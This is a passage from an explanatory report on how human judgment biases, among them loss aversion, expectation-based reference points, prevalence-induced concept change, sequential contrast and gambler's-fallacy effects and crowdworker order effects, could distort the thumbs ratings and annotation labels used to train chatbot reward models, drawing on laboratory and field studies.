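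For thumbs ratings, the acceptance rates are more useful than λ. Participants judged one item at a time, yes or no, and their answers to identical items depended on which other items they had seen. A rater whose threshold moved with recent experience would behave the same way. The reply acknowledges that the task can't separate a changed weight on losses from a changed readiness to say yes, but either would distort a reward model that received only the labels.

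### Expectations as reference points

Recent experience is only one possible reference point. Kahneman and Tversky's original theory used the status quo. In 2006, the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed that people compare an outcome with what they expected. In their model, someone who expected several possible outcomes compares the actual one with each of them, weighting each comparison by that outcome's probability.

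Loss aversion can raise the threshold even when an answer has only one aspect, provided that the user is unsure what to expect. Suppose a user expects an answer of quality 8 half the time and quality 4 the other half, and gets a 6, which is 2 points better than one possibility and 2 points worse than the other. With λ = 2.25, the user's net sense of gain and loss is ½ × 2 − ½ × 2.25 × 2 = −1.25, so an average answer disappoints. An answer would need a quality of about 6.8 to break even, whereas a user who had been certain of getting a 6 would be satisfied with a 6 at any λ. This conclusion follows from the model, but the experiments that test the model are about work and trade.

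*Reference Points and Effort Provision* (Abeler et al., 2011) reports the best-known experiment. Students earned money by counting zeros in tables and could stop whenever they liked. Chance then decided whether they got their earnings or a fixed payment, which was €3 for one group and €7 for the other. Standard economic theory predicts that both groups will work equally hard, because the fixed payment doesn't depend on effort. The €7 group worked more, and many students stopped when their earnings matched their fixed payment.

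Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026), in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, ran a similar experiment with 500 people in San Diego, who transcribed blurry Greek text. Participants decided in advance how many rows to transcribe. They had a 50% chance of earning 20 cents a row, and otherwise got either $20 or nothing regardless of their work. The chance of getting the $20 was 5% in one condition and 45% in the other. Participants chose to transcribe about 26% more rows in the 45% condition.

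The model explains why. Each row adds 10 cents to expected earnings, but someone who might well get $20 sees low earnings as a loss, and extra work shrinks that loss. For someone who will probably get nothing, extra work raises expectations and so makes getting nothing more disappointing. If a person weighs losses more than gains, at λ = 2, an extra row is worth 14 cents when the $20 is likely and 6 cents when getting nothing is likely. For a person who weighs gains more than losses, at λ = 0.5, the figures are 8 and 12 cents, so this person should work less when the $20 is likely.

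That reversal could explain why early experiments supported expectation-based reference points while several later ones found weak or contradictory effects. Campos-Mercade and colleagues argue that earlier researchers assumed everyone is loss-averse and so averaged over people who respond in opposite directions. Campos-Mercade and colleagues measured each person's λ from 30 separate decisions about work at certain and uncertain rates of pay. Among the 453 people with usable estimates, 71% were loss-averse and 29% were gain-seeking, though half of the estimates were too imprecise to tell which. People with higher λ tended to respond more strongly to the likely $20, but the correlation was only 0.18. Gain-seeking participants also worked slightly more on average, although the model predicts they should work less.

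A second experiment fits the theory better. The researchers gave 1,024 people in Bonn an object such as a thermos or a picnic mat and let them keep it or trade it. Some knew they had a 50% chance of being made to trade regardless of their choice, which should weaken the expectation of keeping the object and make loss-averse people more willing to give it up. Gain-seeking participants did respond in the opposite direction here. The researchers had classified people beforehand by asking them to rate, from 0 to 8 and without payment, how much they liked and wanted a different pair of objects, one of which they had been holding. This measure is closer to a thumbs rating than measures based on gambles are.

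### How people feel about the reference point

A reference point can also be a goal or a price. Mellers and Yin (2023), in *Reference-Point Theory*, describe an earlier study that used expected exam grades, exercise targets and headphone prices. Some participants, for example, imagined expecting a B and rated from −5 to 5 how they would feel about getting the B, an A or a C. Others did the same for an expected D. People who felt good about the expected outcome reacted more strongly to a worse one than to a better one, as loss aversion predicts, but people who felt bad about it reacted more strongly to the better one.

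Part of this pattern may come from the method. Someone who rates the B a 3 has only two points above it and eight below. Sorting people by their own noisy ratings also exaggerates the difference, because a person who happens to rate the B too high will appear to gain little from an A and lose a lot from a C. Random assignment reduces the sorting problem. In a new study, Mellers and Yin randomly assigned 776 participants to better or worse reference jobs, such as one paying $50,000 or one paying $30,000, and offered a risky alternative that paid $10,000 more or less. They report that, across three studies, people who felt good about the safe option were often loss-averse and people who felt bad about it were often gain-seeking.

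If this carries over to chatbots, λ would depend on how good users expect the chatbot to be. Users of an excellent chatbot would resent a lapse more than they enjoyed an improvement, while users of a poor one would do the reverse. A developer could not use a single λ to correct even one person's ratings over time.

### Seeing one option alone

A reference point can also be missing. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked people what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered $27 for the larger one and $19 for the smaller one. Among people who saw only one, those shown the smaller dictionary offered more ($24) than those shown the larger one ($20).

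Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to judge in isolation. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, so the number has little effect on their judgment until they can compare it with another dictionary's. A torn cover is easy to recognize as a defect even without a comparison.

Someone giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down usually sees only one answer, like the person who sees one dictionary. Tone and layout are obvious, but it is hard to tell from a single answer whether it left out an important exception or whether a shorter formula would have worked. Suppose answer A is more accurate than answer B by 1.0 and less polished by 0.6. A rater who sees both and weighs the two qualities equally prefers A by 0.4. If accuracy counts for only half as much when raters see one answer at a time, A falls behind by 0.1 and gets fewer thumbs-up. A change in the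 weights can therefore reverse the order of the answers, unlike a shift in the threshold that is independent of the answer.

Side-by-side comparisons aren't always more accurate than single ratings, because they can draw attention to differences that nobody would notice or care about in use. The number of entries in a dictionary matters because the owner will eventually look up a word that a smaller one lacks, but whether a third worked example matters in an answer about spreadsheets depends on the user. Experts may also not need a comparison, since an experienced programmer, for example, already knows what good code looks like.

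### Satisfaction ratings

Some studies look for loss aversion in satisfaction surveys rather than gambles. In *The Asymmetric Impact of Negative and Positive Attribute-Level Performance on Overall Satisfaction and Repurchase Intentions*, Mittal, Ross and Baldasare (1998) analysed surveys of patients and car owners. They found that poor performance on one attribute of a service or car lowered overall satisfaction more than good performance raised it. These surveys are closer to chatbot feedback than bets are, because a thumbs rating also combines several attributes into one judgment.

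The survey evidence is also less conclusive than a randomised experiment. Customers who are already angry may mark down every attribute, and the surveys can't fully separate the anger from its cause. If most customers are content, a bad attribute also has more room to lower a score than a good one has to raise it. The asymmetry could even be reasonable. Someone with no reference point could still judge a car with superb seats and failing brakes to be a bad car, and the same goes for a well-written answer with a wrong formula.

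According to Mellers and Yin, some experiments that ask people directly about pleasure and displeasure found stronger reactions to losses, some found stronger reactions to gains, and others found equal reactions. Studies of how consumers choose brands suggest that losses weigh modestly more than gains. Brown and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis of 109 estimates from such studies, which gave a λ of 1.49, or 1.73 after adjusting for differences between the studies.

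### From gambles to texts

Many studies have estimated λ, but few involve anything like a thumbs rating. Of the studies that Brown and colleagues analysed, 83% used money as the reward. Three-quarters of the estimates used zero as the reference point, and only 3% used what people expected. The analysis also leaves out experiments that compare buying and selling prices, because most were not designed to measure λ. Brown and colleagues found no clear difference between monetary and other rewards, but they had few studies of other rewards.

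A person's λ for money may not apply to that person's other decisions. Campos-Mercade and colleagues also gave their San Diego participants lottery choices. The average λ was similar for the lotteries (1.48) and the decisions about work (1.65), but the two values had a correlation of only 0.09 across participants, and the lottery λ did not predict who would respond to the likely $20. Measurement error must account for some of this. Even so, a developer who measured annotators' loss aversion with gambles would have little reason to use the result to correct their ratings of text.

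Loss aversion also depends on the stakes. Zeif and Yechiam found none at $6, and most disappointing answers waste a few seconds of the user's time, which is presumably closer to losing $6 than to losing $100. An answer that deletes someone's files does much more harm. If the pattern holds for texts, people would give extra weight to shortfalls mainly when an error is serious, and paid annotators, who don't suffer the consequences, might show less loss aversion than users do.

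Inertia would also affect ratings differently from bets. A person who can't be bothered to think about a bet rejects it, which looks like loss aversion. A chatbot user who can't be bothered to rate a response doesn't click, so inertia reduces the number of ratings without making them more negative. Annotators have to click one thumb or the other, and neither is the status quo, so inertia wouldn't favor either.

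The role of expectations is more likely to carry over to chatbot users, but researchers told people the exact probabilities in the experiments on work and trade, while chatbot users have to learn from experience how good the answers usually are. Busch and Pachur (2024), in *Is there a Description-Experience Gap in Loss Aversion?*, reanalysed the available data on gambles to see whether people weigh losses differently when they learn the odds from experience rather than from a description. They found no credible difference, but few of the studies used gambles that mix gains and losses.

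Walasek and Stewart found that the surrounding items affected acceptance rates. This effect doesn't require money or a high λ, but people do have to notice where an item ranks, which is easier for a $10 loss among other losses than for a paragraph of advice. An annotator who rates 64 answers to similar prompts in one sitting is in nearly the same position as the participants in that study, while a user who asks for a formula in the morning and a recipe in the evening has much less to compare.

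## Laboratory and field studies of yes-or-no judgments made in sequence

In Walasek and Stewart's experiments, people's answers to the same bet depended on which other bets they had seen. Other researchers have looked for similar effects in tasks closer to annotation, where one person makes a long series of yes-or-no judgments. Some showed people dots or faces in a laboratory, and others analyzed records from asylum courts, baseball games and job interviews. Most found that earlier items affect later judgments, but the direction of the effect differed between studies.

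### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose an annotator has to flag harmful outputs. The hit rate is the share of harmful outputs they flag, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless outputs they flag by mistake. Signal detection theory, the standard framework for judgments of this kind, converts the two rates into two other measures:

sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

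The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) = 0, z(84%) = 1 and z(16%) = −1. An annotator who flags 84% of harmful outputs and 16% of harmless ones has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. If the annotator becomes more reluctant to flag outputs, the rates might drop to 69% and 7%. Their d′ is still about 2, because they can tell harmful from harmless as well as before, but c has risen to about 0.5.

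The criterion is a person's threshold for saying that the target (whatever they are looking for) is present. Researchers call a high criterion conservative and a low one liberal. An annotator with a liberal criterion for "harmful" flags many outputs, so an output has to be better to win their approval.

### When clear cases become rare

The best-known experiments are in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018). In the first experiment, 21 students saw 1,000 dots, each for half a second, and pressed a key to say whether each was blue. The colours ranged from very purple to very blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the other, the share was also half for the first 200 dots, but then fell in steps to 6%. The first group judged the dots the same way at the end as at the start, while the second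 began to call some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

When clear examples of a category become rare, people widen the category. Levari and colleagues named this prevalence-induced concept change. In a second experiment, with 39 students, they tried to prevent it by warning people that blue dots would become less common, but the category still widened.

In a third experiment, with 91 students, some participants were told to judge a dot the same way if they saw it again. Others got the same instruction and were offered a $10 bonus if they were among the five most consistent. The category widened in every group that saw fewer blue dots. The regression coefficient for this effect was 22.0 with neither the instruction nor the bonus, 27.8 with the instruction alone, and 15.3 with both. The bonus may therefore have helped, but asking for consistency did not help by itself.

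The effect was about as strong when blue dots became rare suddenly instead of gradually (37 students). It reversed when blue dots became more common (22 students), and people stopped calling some borderline dots blue.

The last two experiments tested more complex judgments. In one, 48 students judged a series of 800 faces and began to classify more neutral faces as threats when threatening faces became rare. In the other, 84 students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. In one ambiguous proposal, researchers would give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a remedy for itching. For half the students, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%. These students rejected more of the ambiguous proposals at the end than at the start, while the other half's rejection rate did not change.

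The ethics experiment is the most similar to annotation, because people gave a yes-or-no verdict on a short text. It also had no correct answers, so the researchers could not calculate d′ or c and instead reported curves and regression coefficients. A developer who has only thumbs ratings faces the same problem. All 342 participants across the seven experiments were Harvard students, and some of the groups were small.

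In *'Concept creep' in perceptions of mental illness*, Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024) repeated the design with other texts. They asked 138 students in Germany whether statements such as "A person has few social contacts and tends to withdraw" described part of a mental illness. The students' concept of mental illness widened when clear cases became rare. The effect was small, and the researchers estimated that a study like theirs had only a 65% chance of detecting it.

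### Rare targets that people miss

Earlier research had found that rare targets make people more conservative in signal detection terms, meaning less willing to say yes, whereas the students who judged dots became more liberal. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, describe a simulated baggage check in which people missed far more guns and knives when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 2%. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

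Lyu and colleagues suspected that the difference depended on whether people found out if they were right. They ran the dot task online and analysed the results of 51 people, who each did it twice. People got feedback on whether each answer was correct in one round but not in the other. In both rounds, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after the first 200 dots. People then called fewer dots blue with feedback and more dots blue without it, while their sensitivity hardly changed.

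The researchers attribute the difference to what people notice in each situation. Without feedback, people notice that they keep answering "no", suspect that they have become too strict, and start to say "yes" to doubtful cases. With feedback, they notice their mistakes, most of which are false alarms when targets are rare.

If 500 of 1,000 outputs are harmful, the annotator from the earlier example misses 80 and raises 80 false alarms. If only 100 are harmful, the same annotator misses 16 and raises 144 false alarms, so the feedback consists mostly of complaints about flagging too much.

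Becoming more conservative can even be the best response. With p as the share of harmful outputs, the criterion that minimises total errors in this model is

c = ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

For p = 10% and d′ = 2, the criterion that minimizes total errors is 1.1. Raising the criterion from 0 to 1.1 cuts total errors in 1,000 outputs from 160 to about 70, but the annotator now misses 54 of the 100 harmful outputs instead of 16. The higher criterion is better only if a miss is no worse than a false alarm, which is rarely true of harmful outputs.

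The effect of feedback can also persist after the feedback stops. In a second experiment, people judged whether shapes were rounded or bumpy, in one round with feedback and one without. In the round without feedback, the category widened for people who did that round first, but not for those who had just done the round with feedback. The second group apparently kept the strict criterion they had learned.

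Much more evidence supports the low-prevalence effect than supports concept change. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, where people look for a target among other objects. When targets were rare, the criterion was 1.80 standard deviations more conservative (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), but sensitivity did not change reliably. Feedback after every trial was associated with a shift 0.97 larger, although the interval is wide (0.08 to 1.86). Larger differences in prevalence also produced larger shifts.

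The figure of 1.80 is probably too high, but the direction of the shift is more certain. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can be a sign of publication bias, and Caruso and colleagues could use fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria because the rest lacked the necessary data. The low-prevalence effect in visual search also differs from the effect in the dot experiments in its relation to feedback, which seems to strengthen the visual search effect but is not necessary for it.

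### Weaker results in medical images

Medical images have a correct answer, but people often can't be sure of it. The participants in Wolfe (2022), *How one block of trials influences the next*, were in effect annotators. They were 803 users of an image-labelling app that offers cash prizes, and they classified pictures of skin as showing a melanoma or a harmless mole. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked 25 novices and 21 medical professionals to find abnormal blood cells. In both studies, people who received feedback became less willing to call an image abnormal when the share of abnormal images fell from 50% to 20%. The professionals' shift was smaller than the novices'.

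In *Hip fracture or not?*, Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2023) showed X-rays to doctors and medical students and gave no feedback during the task. They counted participants as experts if they saw hip fractures in their daily work. Fractures appeared in 80% of the images in one set and 20% in the other.

The three studies found these average criteria without feedback:

| Study | Participants | Targets common | Targets rare |
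|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe | App users | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe | Novices | 0.04 | −0.09 |
| Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe | Professionals | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Novices | 0.00 | −0.11 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Experts | −0.07 | 0.05 |

The blood-cell figures are for people who did the no-feedback round first. Four of the five groups became slightly more liberal, as expected under concept change, but none of the shifts was statistically significant. In the X-ray study, the difference between experts and novices was barely significant (p = 0.04).

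The blood-cell paper's review of earlier work suggests when to expect each effect. The category widens most reliably when it has no clear definition and people have neither feedback nor prior knowledge of how common the targets are. People who know that targets are rare tend to become conservative even without feedback. This could explain the experts' results in the X-ray study, since they may have brought expectations from their own clinics.

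Wolfe also found that feedback had lasting effects. After a round with feedback, people were more conservative in the next round if the first had few melanomas and more liberal if it had many. The time between rounds, which could be more than a day, made no significant difference. Rounds without feedback had no reliable effect on the next round.

### What rare faults could do to labels

None of these experiments used chatbot answers, so their relevance to labelling is an inference. As a model improves, bad outputs become rare, and annotators face much the same change as the students who saw fewer blue dots. Annotators may start to flag milder faults if they never find out whether they were right, or miss more real faults if they are corrected, for example through test questions with known answers.

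The next table shows how much this could matter for an annotator with a d′ of 2. The half-point shifts are invented for illustration.

| | Outputs that are bad | Criterion | Outputs flagged | Bad outputs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | 0 | 36% | 16% |
| New model, same criterion | 10% | 0 | 23% | 16% |
| New model, annotator without feedback | 10% | −0.5 | 37% | 7% |
| New model, annotator with feedback | 10% | +0.5 | 13% | 31% |

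The new model produces a third as many bad outputs as the old one. But when the annotator gets no feedback, the share of outputs flagged rises slightly, and a developer could conclude that the new model is no better. This is the harmful case from the earlier calculations, in which the threshold for approval rises with the quality of the answers. When the annotator gets feedback, the share flagged falls sharply, but the annotator approves almost a third of the bad outputs.

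Either shift mainly distorts comparisons between batches. Labels from a single batch could still rank its outputs correctly if the annotators' criterion stays the same throughout.

A moving standard isn't always an error. Levari and colleagues point out that a shopper should accept speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones become scarce, but that a police officer should not start to treat jaywalking as assault when violent crime falls. "Harmful" is meant to be a fixed category like assault, but "good answer" may be more like "ripe", since what counts as good reasonably depends on what chatbots can do. A developer looking for a strong model's remaining flaws might prefer annotators who have become pickier.

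The timescale also differs. The students judged hundreds of dots in one session, while a model improves over months, during which the annotators may change. We can't tell from the laboratory experiments whether a category keeps widening over months, or whether people return to their old standard after a weekend.

### Judges, loan officers and umpires

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually can't control the mix of cases, so many ask the narrower question of whether a person's last decision affects the next one.

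Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, examined three groups of professionals. The first was 357 US asylum judges, who made about 150,000 decisions and granted asylum in 29% of cases. Courts assign cases to judges at random, and judges hear them in the order of filing, so a strong case should not tend to be followed by a weaker one. But judges were 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum if they had granted it in the previous case. Many judges grant or deny almost everything, which leaves little room for an effect. In the groups of cases where the effect was strongest, it reached 3.3 points. The researchers estimate that about 2% of those decisions would have gone the other way without the influence of the previous decision.

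The second group consisted of loan officers in India who reviewed real loan files in an experiment. The files came in random order, and the officers were told that their decisions would not affect any actual loan. According to Chicago Booth's *What's Next, Heads or Tails?*, there were 188 officers with an average of ten years' experience in banking. Officers paid a small amount for every loan they approved, good or bad, were 8 percentage points less likely to approve a loan if they had approved the previous one. The effect was much weaker among officers paid for accuracy.

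The third group was baseball umpires, who decide whether a pitch passed through an area called the strike zone. Cameras record where each pitch went, so the researchers could compare calls on pitches in the same location. Umpires were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike if they had called the previous pitch a strike. The effect more than doubled for pitches near the edge of the zone.

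Asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires all followed a yes with a no, or a no with a yes, more often than the cases justified. This may be a contrast effect, in which a good case makes the next one look worse. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue favour the gambler's fallacy, in which people underestimate how often streaks occur by chance. A judge who has just granted asylum would then expect the next case to be weak before opening the file, and that expectation could decide a doubtful case.

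If the cause is contrast, a very strong case should affect the next decision more than one that only just succeeded, whereas under the gambler's fallacy only the previous yes or no should matter. In the asylum and loan data, the quality of the previous case had no further effect once the researchers accounted for the decision in that case. This is weak evidence for the gambler's fallacy because they could measure quality only roughly, and they acknowledge that they can't rule out contrast.

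The most recent decision had the strongest effect on the next one, even when the number of recent approvals was the same. This suggests that people were not aiming for a certain share of approvals, because then it should not matter where in the last few cases an approval occurred.

### Speed dates and interviews

Other field studies provide better evidence of contrast. Bhargava and Fisman (2014), in *Contrast Effects in Sequential Decisions*, studied speed dating, where people meet a series of partners and decide whether to see each one again. People were less likely to say yes to someone if the person they had met just before was attractive. Only recent partners had this effect, and it came almost entirely from men's decisions. In an earlier version of the study, Bhargava (2012) also found that the effect grew in proportion to the previous partner's attractiveness, which contrast predicts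 but a simple gambler's fallacy does not. The effect was strongest when the partner being judged was moderately attractive, and so presumably near the threshold for a yes, and it weakened somewhat with experience.

*Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments* (Radbruch and Schiprowski, 2024) is the largest of these studies of contrast, covering about 29,000 interviews for a German study grant and 8,000 for jobs at a consulting company. Each candidate also received two independent assessments from other people, which provided a measure of quality that did not depend on the interviewer. The order of candidates was close to random.

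Interviewers rated a candidate lower if the previous candidate was better. The previous candidate's quality had about 25% as much influence as the candidate's own quality in the grant interviews, and about 45% as much in the job interviews. A candidate who followed a "yes" was about 15% less likely to get a "yes" in the grant interviews and 40% less likely in the job interviews. Overall, 37% of grant interviews and 30% of job interviews ended in a "yes", so the drops were roughly 6 and 12 percentage points. The effect carried over to the final decisions, even though interviewers could revise their ratings before the committee met.

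The influence was stronger when the two candidates were similar, for instance in gender or field of study, and weaker after a longer break. It also faded as interviewers saw more candidates in the same series, but experience from earlier series did not reduce it. The grant organisation told interviewers about the problem, but this had no effect, much like the warnings in the dot experiments.

Radbruch and Schiprowski explain the pattern through memory. An interviewer compares each candidate with those who come to mind, who tend to be recent and similar. This also fits their finding that the previous candidate's strength on one quality mainly affected the rating of the same quality. They conclude that a simple gambler's fallacy does not fit the data, though a more complicated version could account for parts of it.

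If annotators behave like these interviewers, the effect should be strongest when they judge several answers to the same prompt in a row, because those answers are recent and similar. Later studies have looked directly for order effects among crowdworkers.

### Why the direction differs

Not every study finds that people's judgments move away from the previous item. Radbruch and Schiprowski cite research in which doctors were more likely to make a decision if they had made the same one in the previous case. Results also differ across studies of attractiveness. Medical Xpress (2024) describes a British experiment from 2021 in which people looked at one face without rating it, and their ratings of the next face showed contrast. According to the article, the direction may depend on whether people judge the previous face or only look at it.

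Two competing processes may explain this. Seeing an attractive face may raise the standard for the next one, while giving a high rating may make people inclined to give another. When people look at the first face without rating it, only the raised standard would affect their next rating. If this is right, contrast might be more common among chatbot users, who read many answers and rate few, than among annotators, who rate everything. But the interviewers rated every candidate and still showed contrast, so this can't be the whole explanation.

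The studies also differ in what people knew about the standard. Umpires have an official strike zone and years of practice, and their calls shifted by only 1.5 points. The shift was several times as large for interviewers, who had broad criteria such as motivation and intellectual ability. Thumbs ratings usually come with even less guidance, which would suggest a larger effect, but these studies differ in too many other ways to show that vague criteria cause larger shifts.

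People who can see each other's votes may also copy them, which researchers call herding. The interviewers could not do this because each assessed candidates independently and did not discuss them before the final meeting. Thumbs ratings in a chatbot are usually private too, so herding is less likely there than on a website that shows how many readers found a review helpful.

Each process would require a different correction. To correct for contrast, a developer needs to know the quality of the previous answer. Correcting for the gambler's fallacy requires only the previous label. Correcting for concept change requires the recent mix of good and bad answers and a record of any feedback the annotator received.

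Correcting in the wrong direction would make the labels worse. A developer who assumes that annotators behave like the loan officers might raise the estimated approval rate by 8 points for answers that follow a thumbs-up. If an annotator instead leans 8 points towards repeating the last label, this correction increases the error from 8 points to 16. If half the annotators lean one way and half the other, the average effect is zero and the developer may not notice a problem.

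Estimating the effect separately for each annotator requires many labels from each one. If an annotator gives a thumbs-up about half the time, an 8-point effect needs roughly 600 labels to reach two standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance. A 1.5-point effect, like the umpires', needs about 18,000.

Differences in leniency can also hide the effect. Lenient annotators give many thumbs-up in a row and strict ones give few, so in pooled data a thumbs-up tends to follow a thumbs-up even if order influences nobody. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue had the same problem with judges, and compared each decision with the average of that judge's other decisions. Including the current decision in the average would have created a small false tendency to alternate.

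An 8-point effect is also modest compared with real differences in quality. In the earlier model with k = 2, a drop from 50% to 42% in an answer's chance of a thumbs-up is equivalent to raising the threshold by 0.16 points. Answers A and B were 0.5 points apart, so an effect of this size could change many individual labels without reversing the order of the two answers.

Showing answers in random order helps with contrast effects and the gambler's fallacy, because good and bad answers then follow the same mix of earlier answers on average. But randomising within each batch does not prevent concept change when a new model makes bad answers rare, because they are rare in the later batch whatever the order.

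## Order effects in crowdworkers' labels

Developers often buy labels from crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks on websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. A worker typically judges a batch of items one at a time. This resembles the interviewers' job, but crowdworkers usually have less training and know less about the range of items to expect.

### Five circles in every order

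Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, used a task with a correct answer. They showed 240 workers five circles of different sizes, one at a time, and asked where each circle ranked in size among the five. Workers answered on a ten-step scale from the lowest 10% to the highest 10%. They knew how many circles to expect and earned more for accurate answers, but they could not change an answer later. Five circles can appear in 120 orders, and two workers saw each order.

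The average scores of the five circles were close together when the circles appeared first and further apart when they appeared last. The two smallest circles scored lower the later they appeared, and the largest scored higher, though its score changed less. Someone who has seen only one circle can't know whether the next will be bigger or smaller, so it makes sense to stay near the middle of the scale. Even when they appeared first, large circles scored higher than small ones, perhaps because workers compared them with the shapes in the instructions or with the screen.

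In a second experiment, 50 workers each rated ten circles. Half saw five small circles and then five large ones, while the other half saw the five large ones twice. The last five circles were the same for everyone, but their average rating was 8.99 out of 10 after small circles and 6.78 after large ones. The task itself explains most of that gap, because workers had to place each circle within their own set of ten. Perfect answers would have averaged 8 after small circles and 5.5 after large ones. Better evidence of an order effect comes from the workers who saw the large circles twice, and rated them 7.94 on average the first time and 6.78 the second.

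A third experiment used an order designed to mislead. With the circles numbered from 1 (smallest) to 5 (largest), 50 workers saw them in the order 1, 3, 4, 5, 2. Forty of them scored circles 1 and 2 the wrong way round. Poor memory explains only part of this, because 16 of the 25 workers who correctly recalled afterwards which of the two was larger had still scored them wrongly. Another 50 workers saw the order 2, 3, 4, 5, 1, and only one got the pair wrong.

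### Scoring by rank so far

Wang and Pananjady explain these results with a simple formula:

score of the item in position t = r/(t + 1) + noise

Here r is the item's rank among the items seen so far, counting up from the worst. The first item gets ½ because there is nothing to compare it with. The second gets ⅓ if it is worse than the first and ⅔ if it is better. In the misleading order, the noise-free scores are 0.50, 0.67, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.33, so circle 2 ends up below circle 1, as it did for most workers.

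This way of scoring provably has the lowest expected squared error of any method if all orders are equally likely and the worker knows only how the items so far compare. A conscientious worker would therefore show the same order effect, and neither a bonus for accuracy nor a test for inattention would remove it.

They also prove that a different scale would not help if the score depends only on an item's position and its rank among the items seen so far, and a higher rank in a given position always earns a higher score. Consider four items, numbered from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), shown in the order 1, 3, 4, 2 or 4, 1, 2, 3. The opening item gets the same score, s, in both orders. In the first order, the last item ranks second from the bottom but needs a score above s, because it is better than the opening item. In the second, the last item ranks third from the bottom but needs a score below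 s, because it is worse than the opening item. The lower rank in the last position would therefore need the higher score, which contradicts the assumption.

The workers gave numerical scores, but we can extend the formula to binary labels by supposing that a worker says "yes" to any score above ½ and picks at random at exactly ½. The first item then gets a random label, and the second gets a "yes" only if it beats the first. With five items in random order, the second-best item gets a "yes" 75% of the time when it appears second and 100% of the time when it appears last. The second-worst item gets a "yes" 25% of the time when it appears second and never when it appears last. A reward model trained on these labels would rank the items correctly but underestimate the gaps between them, much as it does when thresholds vary independently of the answer.

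### Reversing the formula

The correction uses the same formula in reverse. An algorithm goes through the scores in the order the worker gave them, finds the rank that best fits each score, and inserts the item at that rank in a growing list. In the misleading order, the last score is 0.33, or 2/6, so the algorithm correctly places circle 2 second from the bottom.

Without noise, the algorithm always recovers the true ranking. If the order is random and the noise in each score is at most δ, items are misplaced on average by a fraction of the list's length proportional to δ. Wang and Pananjady prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Ranking by raw scores does worse in long lists because, even with very little noise, it puts the first item near the middle whatever its quality.

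Real workers have some idea of what to expect, so a fuller version of the algorithm assumes the worker has already seen n₀ imaginary items. The formula becomes r/(n₀ + t + 1). A large n₀ represents an experienced worker and leaves the ranking by raw scores almost unchanged.

The correction did not help in the main experiment. Ranking the circles by raw scores worked well across all 120 orders, and the algorithm over-corrected, especially when n₀ was small. When n₀ is zero, it ignores the first circle's score, even though that score contained some information. The algorithm did reduce the error in the other two experiments, where the researchers had chosen orders that would expose the bias, but for the ten circles it did so only when n₀ was 5 or 10. The researchers plot these gains without giving percentages, and they suggest using the algorithm alongside raw scores.

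A developer correcting thumbs ratings this way would have less information. A score of 0.33 for the fifth item points to a single rank, while a thumbs-down means only that the item is probably in the lower half. The developer would also have to estimate n₀ for each annotator. The correction may be unnecessary for annotators who have labelled thousands of similar items. Wang and Pananjady make this point about full-time graders of exam essays, who develop an accurate sense of the range by seeing so many essays.

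### Starting with good or bad items

People who test search engines need judgments of how relevant each document is to a query. In *The effect of threshold priming and need for cognition on relevance calibration*, Scholer, Kelly and colleagues (2013) examined whether the first documents people judge change the standard they apply to later ones. Their 82 participants, recruited at a university, began with documents of high, medium or low relevance and then judged a mixed set. According to the summary in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024), people who had seen low-relevance documents first tended to give later documents higher scores, an effect Scholer and colleagues call threshold priming. Because participants chose from several grades of relevance, the result shows which way a yes-or-no threshold would probably move, but not how far.

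Toker, Sarne and Schler found a similar effect in a larger study of product reviews, *Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process*. In 17 experiments, 1,640 crowdworkers rated how positive each review was, from 1 to 5. Workers who started with the most positive reviews gave lower scores overall, and those who started with the most negative ones gave higher scores. Results on Prolific and Mechanical Turk were almost identical.

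The researchers measured error by comparing each score with the average from a large group who had seen the reviews in random order. Errors were 19% larger for the first five reviews than for the last five, and they were still falling after 15 reviews. The researchers then had some workers rate three extra reviews first and discarded those ratings. They chose these reviews using rules derived from earlier data, which called for a first review that was not extreme, a second that was very negative, and a third that was close to neutral.

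Even a perfect worker makes some error on this scale, because the true averages are fractions and the scores are whole numbers. Toker and colleagues subtract that unavoidable part, and the remaining error was:

| Reviews | No extra reviews | Three random reviews | Three chosen reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, main set | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Food, second set | 0.44 | not tested | 0.34 |
| Hotels | 0.21 | not tested | 0.16 |

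In the main set, the chosen reviews reduced the avoidable error by 19%. The unavoidable error was about 0.19, so the reduction in total error was closer to 14%. The rules came from food reviews but also worked for hotels, which suggests that they depend on the range of sentiment rather than the subject. Order may still have mattered despite the lower average error. The "true" scores also come from workers who were subject to order effects, although random order should have balanced out most of these.

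### From one label to the next

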